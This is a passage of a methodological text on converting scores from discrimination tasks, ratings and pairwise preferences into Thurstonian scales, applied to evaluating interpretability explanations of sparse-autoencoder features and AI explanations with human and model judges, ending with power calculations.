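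The triangle test also needs some triplets with two weak items and one strong, and others with two strong items and one weak. If the odd item is always the strong one, judges may notice and start picking the strongest, and the triangle formula will then overestimate their d′. Frijters recommends either using all six arrangements or openly asking for the strongest item. He also suggests asking which two items are most similar, since people often say that all three seem different.

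### Matching and sorting

In the duo–trio test, the judge picks whichever item is closer to the reference. Two things have to go right. The judge's impressions must put the two items in the correct order, which happens with probability p = Φ(d′/√2). The reference must also fall on the correct side of the midpoint between them, which happens with probability q = Φ(d′/√6). If both go wrong, the errors cancel and the answer is right anyway. So

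p(correct) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

At a d′ of 1, p is 0.76 and q is 0.66, which gives 0.50 + 0.08, or 58%. q is lower than p because the judge's impression of the reference varies too. 2-AFC doesn't have this source of error because it uses a named property instead of a reference.

In the tetrad test, a judge who compares distances puts the two lowest impressions in one pair and the two highest in the other. The answer is correct if both items of one kind lie above both items of the other. The formula, with the integral running over all values of x, is

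p(correct) = 1 − 2 ∫ φ(x) [2Φ(x)Φ(x − d′) − Φ(x − d′)²] dx

Another version of the tetrad test names the property and asks for the two strongest items. Its guessing level is 1/6 because there are six possible pairs. Bi and Kuesten (2024), in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, convert 49 correct answers out of 100 in the ordinary tetrad test, or 46 out of 100 in the named version, to a d′ of about 1. Naming the property makes little difference to the score here, because a judge who separates the two pairs usually also knows which pair is stronger. For larger sorting tasks, such as separating two items of one kind from three of another, they cite functions obtained by simulation.

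| d′ | 3-AFC | Triangle | Tetrad | Duo–trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 48.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 52.2% |
| 1 | 63.4% | 41.8% | 49.4% | 58.2% |
| 1.5 | 76.6% | 50.6% | 64.1% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 60.5% | 77.8% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 78.1% | 94.3% | 87.6% |

The three tasks that don't name a property are very poor at detecting small differences. A judge with a d′ of 0.5 scores 15 percentage points above chance in 3-AFC but only about 2 points above chance in the triangle test. When the two kinds of item are nearly the same, the odd one is almost as likely to seem different in the wrong direction as in the right one, and the comparison ignores direction. A triangle score close to 1/3 is therefore weak evidence that judges can't tell the items apart.

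### A judge who knows the two kinds

In *Some Memories are Odder than Others*, O'Connor, Guhl and colleagues describe an alternative to comparing distances for finding the odd one out, called independent observation. The judge puts the three impressions in order and classifies the middle one as high or low. If it is high, two of the items are probably high, so the judge picks the lowest as the odd one. If it is low, the judge picks the highest.

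In the example with the recipe at 1, the lunch sentence at 5 and the clause at 7, a judge who draws the line at 6 would call the lunch sentence low and correctly pick the clause. At a d′ of 1, a judge using this rule gets about 45% of triangle trials right, 3 percentage points more than by comparing distances. But the judge needs to know roughly where the two kinds lie on the scale, which someone who has never seen the feature before doesn't know.

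Versfeld, Dai and Green (1996) show in *The optimum decision rules for the oddity task* that, as with same–different judgments, comparing distances is best when the impressions within a trial are highly correlated, and the other rule is better when they are independent. DetectionTheory, a software package that converts odd-one-out scores to d′, therefore requires the user to specify which rule to assume.

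An explanation can change the rule judges use here too. Suppose judges first do triangle trials without the explanation "legal language, as in contracts and statutes" and then do more with it. They learn from it which property to compare and roughly what a high value looks like. If they also realize that the odd text is always the one that fits the explanation, their score could rise from 42% to 63% with no change in d′. The gain is real, because an explanation should help judges know what to look for. But applying the triangle formula to both scores would wrongly suggest that d′ had risen from 1 to 2.1.

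### When nobody can name the difference

Losing 21 points is a large loss, justified only when naming the property is impossible or would spoil the test. O'Connor and colleagues borrow an example about wine. A novice who doesn't know what Burgundy tastes like can't say which of three glasses contains it, but may still notice that one tastes different from the other two.

A second advantage, Frijters points out, is that the answer key requires only a record of where each item came from, not a measurement of the property. For a feature inside a language model, that record is the feature's activity. A researcher can write odd-one-out trials for thousands of features without knowing what any of them respond to.

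Paulo and Belrose (2025) chose this format in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* because it does not require a written explanation. When a judge predicts a feature's activity from an explanation, a low score could mean either that the feature has no clear pattern or that the explanation missed it. Paulo and Belrose consider a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp what it responds to, and so tell activating texts from others, even if it has no short description. The drawback is that the score no longer measures the quality of an explanation, only whether the activating texts have something recognizable in common.

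### From words to texts

Odd-one-out tasks came into machine learning through *topic models*, programs that sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into themes. A topic is a list of words with probabilities, and researchers used to show a few lists that looked good as evidence that the themes made sense. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) replaced this with a task called *word intrusion*. The researchers added an intruder to the five most probable words in a topic, showed people the six words in random order, and asked them to pick the one that didn't belong.

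Nearly everyone picks "apple" from the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. When the set is car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, people can only guess, and one guess in six will be right. Chang and colleagues chose intruders that were improbable in the topic but probable in another one, because a rare word would have stood out for its rarity alone.

Eight online workers judged each set, and a topic's score was the share who found the intruder. To the researchers' surprise, topic models that did better on the standard measure of quality, predicting the words of new documents, often had topics that made less sense to people.

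Low scores had more than one cause. One topic's five words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis", so at most one found the planted intruder. The seven saw a clear theme and correctly noticed that one of the topic's own words didn't fit it. A mostly coherent group can therefore score below the guessing level, and the wrong answers show which word doesn't fit.

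Chang and colleagues also tried the task on documents. People read a title and the first few sentences, then picked which of four topics didn't belong. Here a wrong answer got partial credit, which was higher when the topic model had assigned less of the document to the chosen topic.

Paulo and Belrose adapted the task from words to passages. They studied features found in the small language model SmolLM2 by *sparse autoencoders*, which split a network's activity into simpler parts. Each trial had four 32-token passages that activated a feature and an intruder of the same length that activated a different feature but not this one. The four activating passages had marks on the tokens where the feature fired, and the intruder had about as many marks on random tokens.

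The two researchers judged 56 features themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. It averaged 78% when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activity, and was lower for weaker examples but still well above guessing.

They then gave the same task to the model judge Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its scores for the 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, close to the agreement between the two researchers (0.87 on a smaller set). The true correlation is probably higher, because people saw only 10 to 20 trials for most features, so chance could move a feature's score by 10 points or more. But the correlation shows only that the same features tended to be easy or hard for people and the model. The model's scores were mostly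 lower, so they can't replace human scores for estimating how many features people would understand.

The human scores correlated less well with scores from tasks that use a written explanation. The correlation was 0.69 with fuzzing, where the judge assesses marked words, and 0.50 with detection, which has no marks. This is consistent with some features being recognizable but badly explained, though it could also reflect the importance of the marks.

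The 65% may be optimistic. The two judges were specialists who build such features, unlike most judges. They also saw several trials about the same feature, so they could have learned its pattern, although they shuffled the order to limit this. The marks may also make the task too easy. Random marks can land on words that no sensible pattern would pick out, so a judge might spot the intruder without seeing what the other four passages share.

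### Turning 65% into d′

No simple formula covers five items, but a short simulation does the job. O'Connor and colleagues used the same method for three items, with 500,000 simulated trials for each setting. For five items, the steps are:

1. Choose a value of d′ to try.
2. Draw four random numbers from a bell curve with mean d′ and standard deviation 1, for the activating passages, and one from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for the intruder.
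3. Calculate the mean of all five numbers and pick the number furthest from it.
4. Record whether that number was the intruder, and repeat 500,000 times.
5. Try other values of d′ until the share of correct picks is 65%.

With that many trials, the simulated percentage is accurate to about 0.1 percentage points. The middle column below shows the procedure's results, and the right-hand column shows the results when step 3 picks the lowest number instead.

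| d′ | Picks the furthest from the mean | Picks the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 32% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 65% |
| 2 | 59% | 79% |
| 2.5 | 72% | 89% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% |

A score of 65% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2 if judges compare distances, and about 1.5 if they pick the passage that fits least. The second rule is plausible here because the intruder was always the passage that didn't activate the feature, which is the kind of fixed arrangement Frijters warns about. A judge who has worked out the pattern from the other passages can look for the one without it. *A table of d′ for M-alternative odd-man-out forced-choice procedures* (Craven, 1992) gives values for 3 to 32 items, also from simulation, which are useful for checking one's own program.

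Both figures assume that the passages differ along a single dimension. Real passages also differ in subject, length and tone, and any of these can make the wrong one look odd. Chang and colleagues told people to attend to the meanings of words and ignore spelling and grammar, which removes some irrelevant differences but not all. When irrelevant differences remain, a low d′ may mean that they obscured the relevant one.

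The simulation also assumes that impressions of both kinds of passage vary equally and that 65% describes a typical feature, but the scores ranged from below 30% to above 80%. Converting each feature's score separately would be better, if there were enough trials for each.

### A strong text among weak ones

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activated the feature, four at one strength and the intruder at another. The judge, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, found the intruder 51% of the time when it activated the feature weakly and the other four did so strongly. When the strengths were reversed, it found the intruder only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

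This can't happen if the judge compares distances and if impressions of both kinds vary equally. The two versions would then be symmetric and have the same score, which couldn't be below 20%.

The model may be picking the passage that fits the pattern least, though Paulo and Belrose don't draw this inference. That passage is usually the intruder when one weak passage is placed among strong ones, but almost never when one strong passage is placed among weak ones. If the model always followed this rule, its 51% score would imply a d′ of about 1.05, which predicts a score of 4% in the reverse version, well below the observed 13%. A judge with a d′ of about 1.2 who picks the worst-fitting passage in 70% of trials and compares distances in the rest would score about 50% and 13%. But that account has two adjustable numbers and only two results to explain, so a close match proves little.

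Unequal variation explains the results just as well. Suppose the judge always compares distances, but impressions of weak passages vary twice as much as impressions of strong ones. If the averages differ by half the weak passages' standard deviation, the simulation gives 48% and 13%. A strong intruder tends to fall in the middle of a scattered group, where one of the weak passages usually looks odder, as "taxis" did among the political words. This also seems plausible, because passages that activate a feature strongly often resemble each other, while weak ones can be a mixture.

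Memory research gives a reason for caution about both decision rules. O'Connor and colleagues had people study a list of words, then pick the odd one out of three. The odd word was either a new word shown with two studied ones or a studied word shown with two new ones. Impressions of studied words usually vary more than impressions of new words, so both rules predicted that people would do better at finding the studied word. In five of six comparisons across four experiments, they did better at finding the new word.

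O'Connor and colleagues suggest that people can recall details about studied words, such as what they thought when they first read them, so two studied words give them more information to use. Strong passages could have a similar advantage if they share several details that weak ones lack. In that case, a single number per passage leaves out important information, and adjusting the spread of the bell curves can't restore it.

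In their experiments, the difference between the two kinds of triplet disappeared when the question named the property ("Which is old?" or "Which is new?"). To find out more, a researcher could similarly ask which of the five passages fits the feature's pattern best or worst. The wrong answers would also help, because a judge who picks the worst fit should err towards passages that other judges rate as fitting poorly, whereas a judge who compares distances should sometimes also err towards the best-fitting one.

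### A pass mark of one half

Intruder detection is now used on models whose inputs are hard for anyone to read. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied it to Boltz-1, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In each trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, saw four stretches of protein that activated a feature and one that didn't, with the relevant amino acids marked. A feature passed if the judge found the intruder at least half the time, and 17 of 141 features passed.

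With five items, the pass mark of 50% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7 if the judge compares distances, or 1.0 if it picks the worst fit. Each feature had 40 trials, so a feature with no pattern would almost never pass by luck. But a score near the pass mark is uncertain by about 8 points either way. One feature failed with 42%, although Jedryszek and Crook checked its description of where proteins bind zinc against a database of known binding sites, and the database supported it. Reporting each score with its margin of error is safer than sorting features into passes and failures.

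The choice of passing threshold is a smaller problem than what the judge recognized. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that used only the identities of the marked amino acids. It found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, slightly more than the model judge's 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with the judge also passed with the rule. So the test mostly picked out features that fire on one particular amino acid. Those features are real patterns, but recognizing them is little evidence that the judge noticed anything about the protein's structure or function. The judge's instructions were to start from the identity of the amino acids, which may have encouraged this.

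Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same marked amino acids as the other four stretches, so that only the context distinguishes them. For the legal-language feature, an equivalent intruder would use the same marked words in an ordinary sentence, such as "the parties went on until midnight" among clauses about the parties to a contract.

They also tested the judge on 20 features that were known to respond to a single amino acid. It found the intruder 17% of the time when limited to 16 tokens of output, which is no better than guessing, and 97% of the time when allowed 512. Without those 20 easy features, the low score would have looked like evidence that the protein model's features made no sense. A study with people can use the same safeguard by including a few sets as obvious as the one with the apple.

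## Ratings and preferences that have no right answer

When judges rate how clear, trustworthy or satisfying an explanation is, or say which of two explanations is better, they are reporting a feeling, and there is no right answer to compare it with. Other ratings do have an answer key, such as ratings of how strongly a feature fires on a text. Confidence ratings can also be checked, because confident answers should be right more often than hesitant ones.

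Questionnaires often mix feelings with claims that a test could check. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces, has eight statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Only the person answering knows whether the explanations "are satisfactory to me". But the scale also includes "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works", and a simulation task could show that someone who agrees is mistaken. Another statement is that the explanations show how accurate the model is. A researcher could instead ask people to estimate the model's accuracy and see how close they get.

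### How impressions become numbers

The Thurstonian model of a rating scale is the yes–no model with more lines. On a five-point scale, four thresholds cut the range of possible impressions into five parts, and the judge reports the part in which the impression falls. If the impressions have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of 1, and θₖ is the threshold between ratings k and k + 1, then

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(θₖ − μ)

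Suppose two groups read the same explanation and form the same impressions of its clarity, with a mean of 0. The strict group's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The lenient group's thresholds are half a standard deviation lower, at −2, −1, 0 and 1. The bottom row of the table is for the strict group reading a clearer explanation, which raises their mean impression by 0.3 standard deviations.

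| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 3.00 |
| Lenient | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 15.9% | 3.48 |
| Strict, clearer explanation | 3.6% | 17.6% | 36.7% | 30.6% | 11.5% | 3.29 |

The lenient group's mean is almost half a point higher, although nobody in it found the explanation clearer. With 100 people in each group, a t-test would find this difference significant about 92% of the time. The strict group rates the clearer explanation lower than the lenient group rates the original, so a researcher who compared the means would choose the wrong explanation.

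Recruiting more people doesn't solve this. The formula contains only the difference θₖ − μ, so strengthening every impression by 0.5 has the same effect on the ratings as lowering every threshold by 0.5. Confidence ratings in yes–no trials avoid the problem because each judge rates matching and non-matching items with the same thresholds, so it is possible to estimate the distance between the two kinds. For clarity ratings, the best equivalent is to have everyone rate both explanations. If that isn't possible, both groups can also rate the same few extra explanations, and a group that rates those higher probably has lower thresholds.

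*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model with a logistic curve instead of a normal one, which makes little practical difference. It includes a separate term for each item because some items get higher ratings than others. But comparisons between conditions are still valid only if the thresholds are the same in each. If an explanation makes people more willing to tick "agree" without changing their impression, the model's estimate of that impression will rise anyway.

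### Do good ratings go with good predictions?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics tested five kinds of explanation. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" and then predicted the model's output for a changed version of the input.

The ratings had no detectable relationship with correct predictions. For film reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between a rating of 5 and a rating of 4 ran from 2.9 percentage points fewer correct predictions to 5.2 points more. For data about people's incomes, it ran from 2.6 fewer to 5.3 more. Hase and Bansal also adjusted the ratings for each student's own average, since people use the scale differently, and again found no clear relationship.

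These intervals do not rule out a useful relationship between ratings and accuracy. If each step on the scale added 5 points of accuracy, someone who gave a 7 would be about 30 points more accurate than someone who gave a 1. The analysis also compared ratings with accuracy after the explanation, not with the improvement the explanation caused. A student might rate an explanation as useless because the answer was already obvious, and then predict correctly.

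The averages for each kind of explanation are no more conclusive. On the income data, a method called LIME had the highest ratings (5.36) and improved accuracy the most, by 11 points. A combination of all the methods came second in the ratings (5.10) and improved accuracy by only 0.3 points, but the margin of error was 10 points either way.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found a clearer conflict. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals from the AI's records, and another listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, so differences in how people used the scale can't explain the results.

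In a simulation task, 183 people predicted an AI's answers about meals, using explanations that either listed ingredients or showed similar meals. They got 64% right with either kind of explanation, but 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar meals. In a second experiment, 65 other people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice and explanations. This time, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they also trusted it more (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale).

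People were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when they saw the explanation people preferred. When the AI was wrong, people with ingredient lists gave the correct answer 48% of the time, compared with 63% for people who saw similar meals. When the AI was right, the figures were 81% and 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. The following results count accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm.

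| Explanation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meals | 78% | 37% | 1.10 | −0.22 | 3.44 |
| Ingredient lists | 81% | 52% | 0.83 | −0.46 | 3.68 |

Higher trust went with a lower criterion and, if anything, a lower ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. So the trust ratings may have accurately reflected how readily people would follow the AI, and they were misleading only as a sign of how well people would use its advice.

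Buçinca and colleagues conclude that ratings don't predict performance, but their data include an exception. Compared with people who received the AI's advice alone, people who also saw explanations trusted the AI more (3.56 against 3.17) and made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). Ratings and performance gave conflicting results only when the comparison was between kinds of explanation.

The experiments are also a warning about simulation tasks, which Buçinca and colleagues call proxy tasks. The simulation task showed no difference between the explanations, while the decision task showed a difference of 15 points when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study the explanations to predict the AI, but can ignore them when making a decision. Their simulation task was unusual, though, because it also told people the true fat content. Someone who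 always predicted that the AI would be correct would have scored 75%, better than people did with the explanations. This particular task predicted decisions poorly, but one that balanced the AI's correct and incorrect answers might do better.

### Satisfied by nothing

A hard test of a rating is whether people give a sham explanation the low score it deserves. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment at a library photocopier. When someone with five pages asked to go first without giving a reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, almost as many as the 94% who agreed when given a real reason.

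Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried this with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw sham ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

Eight of the ten people given sham explanations agreed that they felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real explanations and two of the ten given none. Typical trust ratings were also similar for sham and real explanations, and mostly higher than without any. The explanations may have influenced choices as well. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in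 the group without explanations did.

With ten people per group, similar ratings don't show that sham and real explanations are equally convincing. Four people given real explanations strongly agreed that they had understood, compared with none given sham ones. Eiband and colleagues also didn't test understanding, so the study can't show that people given real explanations learned more.

A larger experiment has since included such a test. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and then did ten more without help. During practice, one group read useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group read sham explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", and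 a third group read none.

In the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the sham group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The advantage over the sham group was significant, but the advantage over no explanation was less certain. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or sham, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A study that measured only this kind of satisfaction would have missed the difference between useful and sham explanations.

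The same researchers had found a similar gain in test scores with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). The sham explanation for a move was "This move is the most advantageous", while the useful one was that the move attacked the king and a rook at once.

Two other ratings in the pension experiment did correlate with performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and thought the explanations had helped them more (r = −0.32). But the website showed people their errors after every test question, and they gave their ratings only at the end. They may have known how well they had done and given the practice and explanations some of the credit.

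The same problem can arise with model judges. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimate the error in each of 60 forecasts of a household's electricity use by choosing one of four ranges. Adding written explanations to the figures they described changed accuracy from 41.7% to 39.2%, a difference well within chance. Always choosing the most common range would have been right 48% of the time. Explanations of this kind had been rated between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence.

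The models' average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92 out of 5 between the barest version of the task and the version with everything. Most of that rise came from the figures. The explanations added 0.11, which wasn't significant in this experiment. Lukassen and colleagues conclude from a further experiment with sham text that explanations raise confidence because text is present, whatever it says. The models were judging explanations they had written themselves, so the results may not carry over to people.

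### When self-ratings are informative

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an explanation gets worse. They invented an AI that sorted line graphs into two classes according to peaks or troughs in one part of the graph. An explanation was meant to highlight that part, and the highlighting was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 graphs with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

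| Correctness of the explanation | Predictions correct | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points |

People's sense of understanding fell more slowly than their performance. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, where predictions were barely better than guessing, 37% still agreed.

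None of the five ratings had an average correlation above 0.24 with the number of correct predictions across all the groups. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 for people with fully correct explanations, and most were close to zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues suggest that self-ratings are informative only when the explanations are correct and people have learned to predict the AI.

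Luck explains part of this pattern. Someone who guesses on 20 questions gets a score with a standard deviation of 11 points, so most of the variation in the two lowest groups was luck. Even if people had rated their own ability perfectly, their ratings would have had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the scores in those groups, compared with about 0.9 in the group with fully correct explanations. Luck explains less at 85% correctness, where people differed more in ability but most of the correlations were still near zero.

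The five ratings agreed closely with one another, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.83. This shows that the statements measure something consistently, which researchers often take as a sign of a good questionnaire. But in this experiment, they mostly measured something other than the ability to predict the AI.

Ratings and test scores don't always conflict. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) studied software that picks a restaurant for a group of friends from their individual ratings. The 271 participants rated their own understanding and did six scored tasks, in which they predicted the software's choice, changed it or checked it for errors. Explanations made no significant difference to either measure. The method of combining the friends' ratings did make a difference, and people who saw restaurants chosen by counting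 ratings above 3 had low scores and low self-ratings. But the highest scores and the highest self-ratings came from different methods.

Participants in this study also rated their understanding before and after the tasks, and their ratings fell. Trying to use what they had learned may have shown them how little they understood, or it may have made them stricter about what counts as understanding. The rating model can't distinguish these possibilities, but either way the timing of a self-rating affects the result.

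Other comparisons also suggest that one measure should not be substituted for another. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, evaluated three kinds of heat map with ratings, scored tasks and automatic measures. According to Baer and colleagues, the best heat map depended on which of the three approaches was used. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which develops a questionnaire about how predictable a system seems, reviews earlier work and reports that how explainable people find a system is strongly related to their trust in it but only modestly to their accuracy.

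### From win rates to a preference scale

As in forced choice, a judge's leniency doesn't matter when the judge picks the better of two explanations. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment turns the choices into a scale. Its simplest version, Case V, assumes equal spreads and independent impressions.

Suppose judges prefer explanation X to Y in 60% of comparisons, Y to Z in 70%, and X to Z in 80%. The distance between two explanations is √2 × z(p), which gives:

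- X to Y: 1.414 × 0.253 = 0.36
- Y to Z: 1.414 × 0.524 = 0.74
- X to Z: 1.414 × 0.842 = 1.19

If all three lie on one line, the distance from X to Z should be 0.36 + 0.74 = 1.10. The observed distance is 1.19, so no set of positions fits perfectly. The usual compromise is to average each explanation's distances from all three, counting the distance from itself as zero. For X this is (0 + 0.36 + 1.19)/3 = 0.52, for Y it is (−0.36 + 0 + 0.74)/3 = 0.13, and for Z it is (−1.19 − 0.74 + 0)/3 = −0.64. Moving Z to zero puts Y at 0.77 and X at 1.16. These positions predict win rates of 61%, 71% and 79%, close to the observed ones.

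The Bradley–Terry model does the same job with a logistic curve. If b is an explanation's position on the scale,

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b_X − b_Y))

The distance between two explanations is then the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. For the three win rates, the distances are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. Averaging them in the same way gives these positions.

| Explanation | Case V | Bradley–Terry |
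|---|---|---|
| X | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| Y | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry values are about 16% larger throughout, so the scales are almost identical apart from the unit. The models' predictions differ more for lopsided comparisons. If X beats Y 90% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time, Case V predicts that X will beat Z 99.5% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 98.8%. It would take more than a thousand comparisons of X and Z to tell which is right. Bradley–Terry is easier to calculate, but Case V uses the same units as d′.

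A preference scale doesn't measure understanding, even though it shares a unit with d′. With 10,000 votes per pair, a researcher would know the distance between X and Y to within about 0.04, but the votes would still measure only which explanation the judges liked better. If X is a fluent sham and Y is accurate but dull, more votes will show more firmly that people like X. Buçinca and colleagues' results show how little preference can have to do with performance. On the Case V scale, the similar meals were 0.43 ahead of the ingredient lists in the simulation task and 0.47 behind them in the decision task.

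A preference scale also has no natural zero. Adding 5 to the positions of X, Y and Z leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. So even if people always preferred the explanation they understood better, the scale couldn't show whether they understood any of the three, because useless explanations would get positions too. By contrast, a d′ of zero means the judge can't tell what the model does from what it doesn't do.

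### Rating, choosing, or picking the best and worst

Researchers who compare AI outputs, including explanations, can ask judges to rate each one (*pointwise* judgment), choose between two (*pairwise* judgment), or pick the best and worst of a larger set, perhaps four (*best–worst* judgment). With four outputs, the two picks determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two. These five comparisons aren't independent, because they all depend on the same four impressions. An output one standard deviation better than three evenly matched others should be picked as best in 55% of sets and as worst in 7%.

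Pairwise choices are not always more reliable than ratings. If each judge rates both outputs with the strict thresholds from the earlier example, then under the model two ratings carry about as much information about a small difference as 1.4 choices, because ratings also record how far apart the outputs seem. This advantage disappears if judges' thresholds drift from one rating to the next, which may well happen over a long session.

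Buçinca and colleagues collected ratings and preferences from the same people, and the two largely agreed. In the decision task, people rated ingredient lists higher for trust (p = 0.01), and 65% chose them as more trustworthy (p = 0.02). For helpfulness, 68% chose ingredient lists (p = 0.006), but the difference in ratings (3.92 versus 3.65) fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). People rated trust every four questions but helpfulness only once for each kind of explanation, which may be why only the trust ratings differed significantly.

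None of the formats removes a preference for length or style. Comparing outputs cancels out a judge's leniency, but not a preference for length, which helps only the longer output. Suppose extra length strengthens the impression an output makes by 0.3 standard deviations and the outputs are otherwise equally good. The longer output will then win 58% of pairwise comparisons. With the strict thresholds, its average rating will be 3.29 instead of 3.00. In a set of four, judges will pick it as best 33% of the time and as worst 18% of the time, instead of 25% each. A side-by-side comparison could make the effect larger, since it draws attention to the difference in length.

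Pairwise and best–worst judgments are also open to position bias, which researchers can balance out by varying the order. The simplest remedy for length bias is to make the outputs equally long. Lukassen and colleagues limited explanations to six bullet points and 200 words for this reason. They also had each model judge both its own explanations and the other model's, because model judges tend to favour text from their own family of models.

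### What ratings are good for

Ratings are quick to collect. In the restaurant experiment by Waterschoot and colleagues, participants rated their own understanding by responding to two statements, while the six scored tasks took those without explanations nearly seven minutes on average. A researcher with 50 draft explanations can use ratings to discard the confusing ones before testing the rest, though this may also discard one that is unpleasant to read but works well.

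Ratings can also measure qualities that have no right answer, such as mental effort. In the simulation task with the meals, people were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, but they rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding (2.94 versus 2.79 out of 5). That difference matters if people have to read such explanations all day.

Satisfaction can be a goal in itself. People who dislike an explanation may stop reading it, and then its accuracy doesn't help them. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people pay attention to an AI and follow its advice, and they recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance. To keep ratings separate from performance, a researcher can ask for ratings before and after the test, without telling people their scores in between.

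## How many judgments each format needs

A study with too few judgments can miss an explanation that works, because judges who understand it may still score near the guessing level by chance. *Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If judges have a d′ of 1, reaching 80% power takes about 16 trials in one format and more than 220 in another.

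### Testing a score against guessing

The researcher sets a pass mark that someone who is only guessing would reach at most 5% of the time. The power is the probability that a judge with the assumed d′ reaches that mark.

In an experiment with 23 trials of 2-AFC, someone who guesses has a 4.7% chance of getting 16 or more right and a 10.5% chance of getting 15 or more, so the pass mark is 16. A judge with a d′ of 1 has a 76% chance of being right on each trial and reaches 16 in 84% of experiments.

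Christensen gives an approximate formula for the number of trials, which replaces the binomial distribution with a normal one:

n = { [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀) }²

Here p₀ is the guessing level and p₁ is the score a judge with the assumed d′ should get. For a 5% risk of a false positive, z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. For 2-AFC at a d′ of 1, the part in curly brackets is (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.427)/0.260 = 4.54. Its square is 20.6, which rounds up to 21 trials.

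Christensen sees no reason to use the approximation when a computer can do the exact calculation. But the formula does show that the number of trials depends most on the gap between the expected score and the guessing level. Halving that gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

| Format | Expected score at d′ = 1 | Trials, approximate | Trials, exact | Trials, stable | Trials at d′ = 0.5, approximate |
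|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-AFC | 63.4% | 16 | 16 | 22 | 65 |
| 2-AFC | 76.0% | 21 | 23 | 26 | 79 |
| Tetrad | 49.4% | 56 | 61 | 65 | 710 |
| Triangle | 41.8% | 198 | 202 | 220 | 2,740 |
| Duo–trio | 58.2% | 226 | 228 | 241 | 3,090 |

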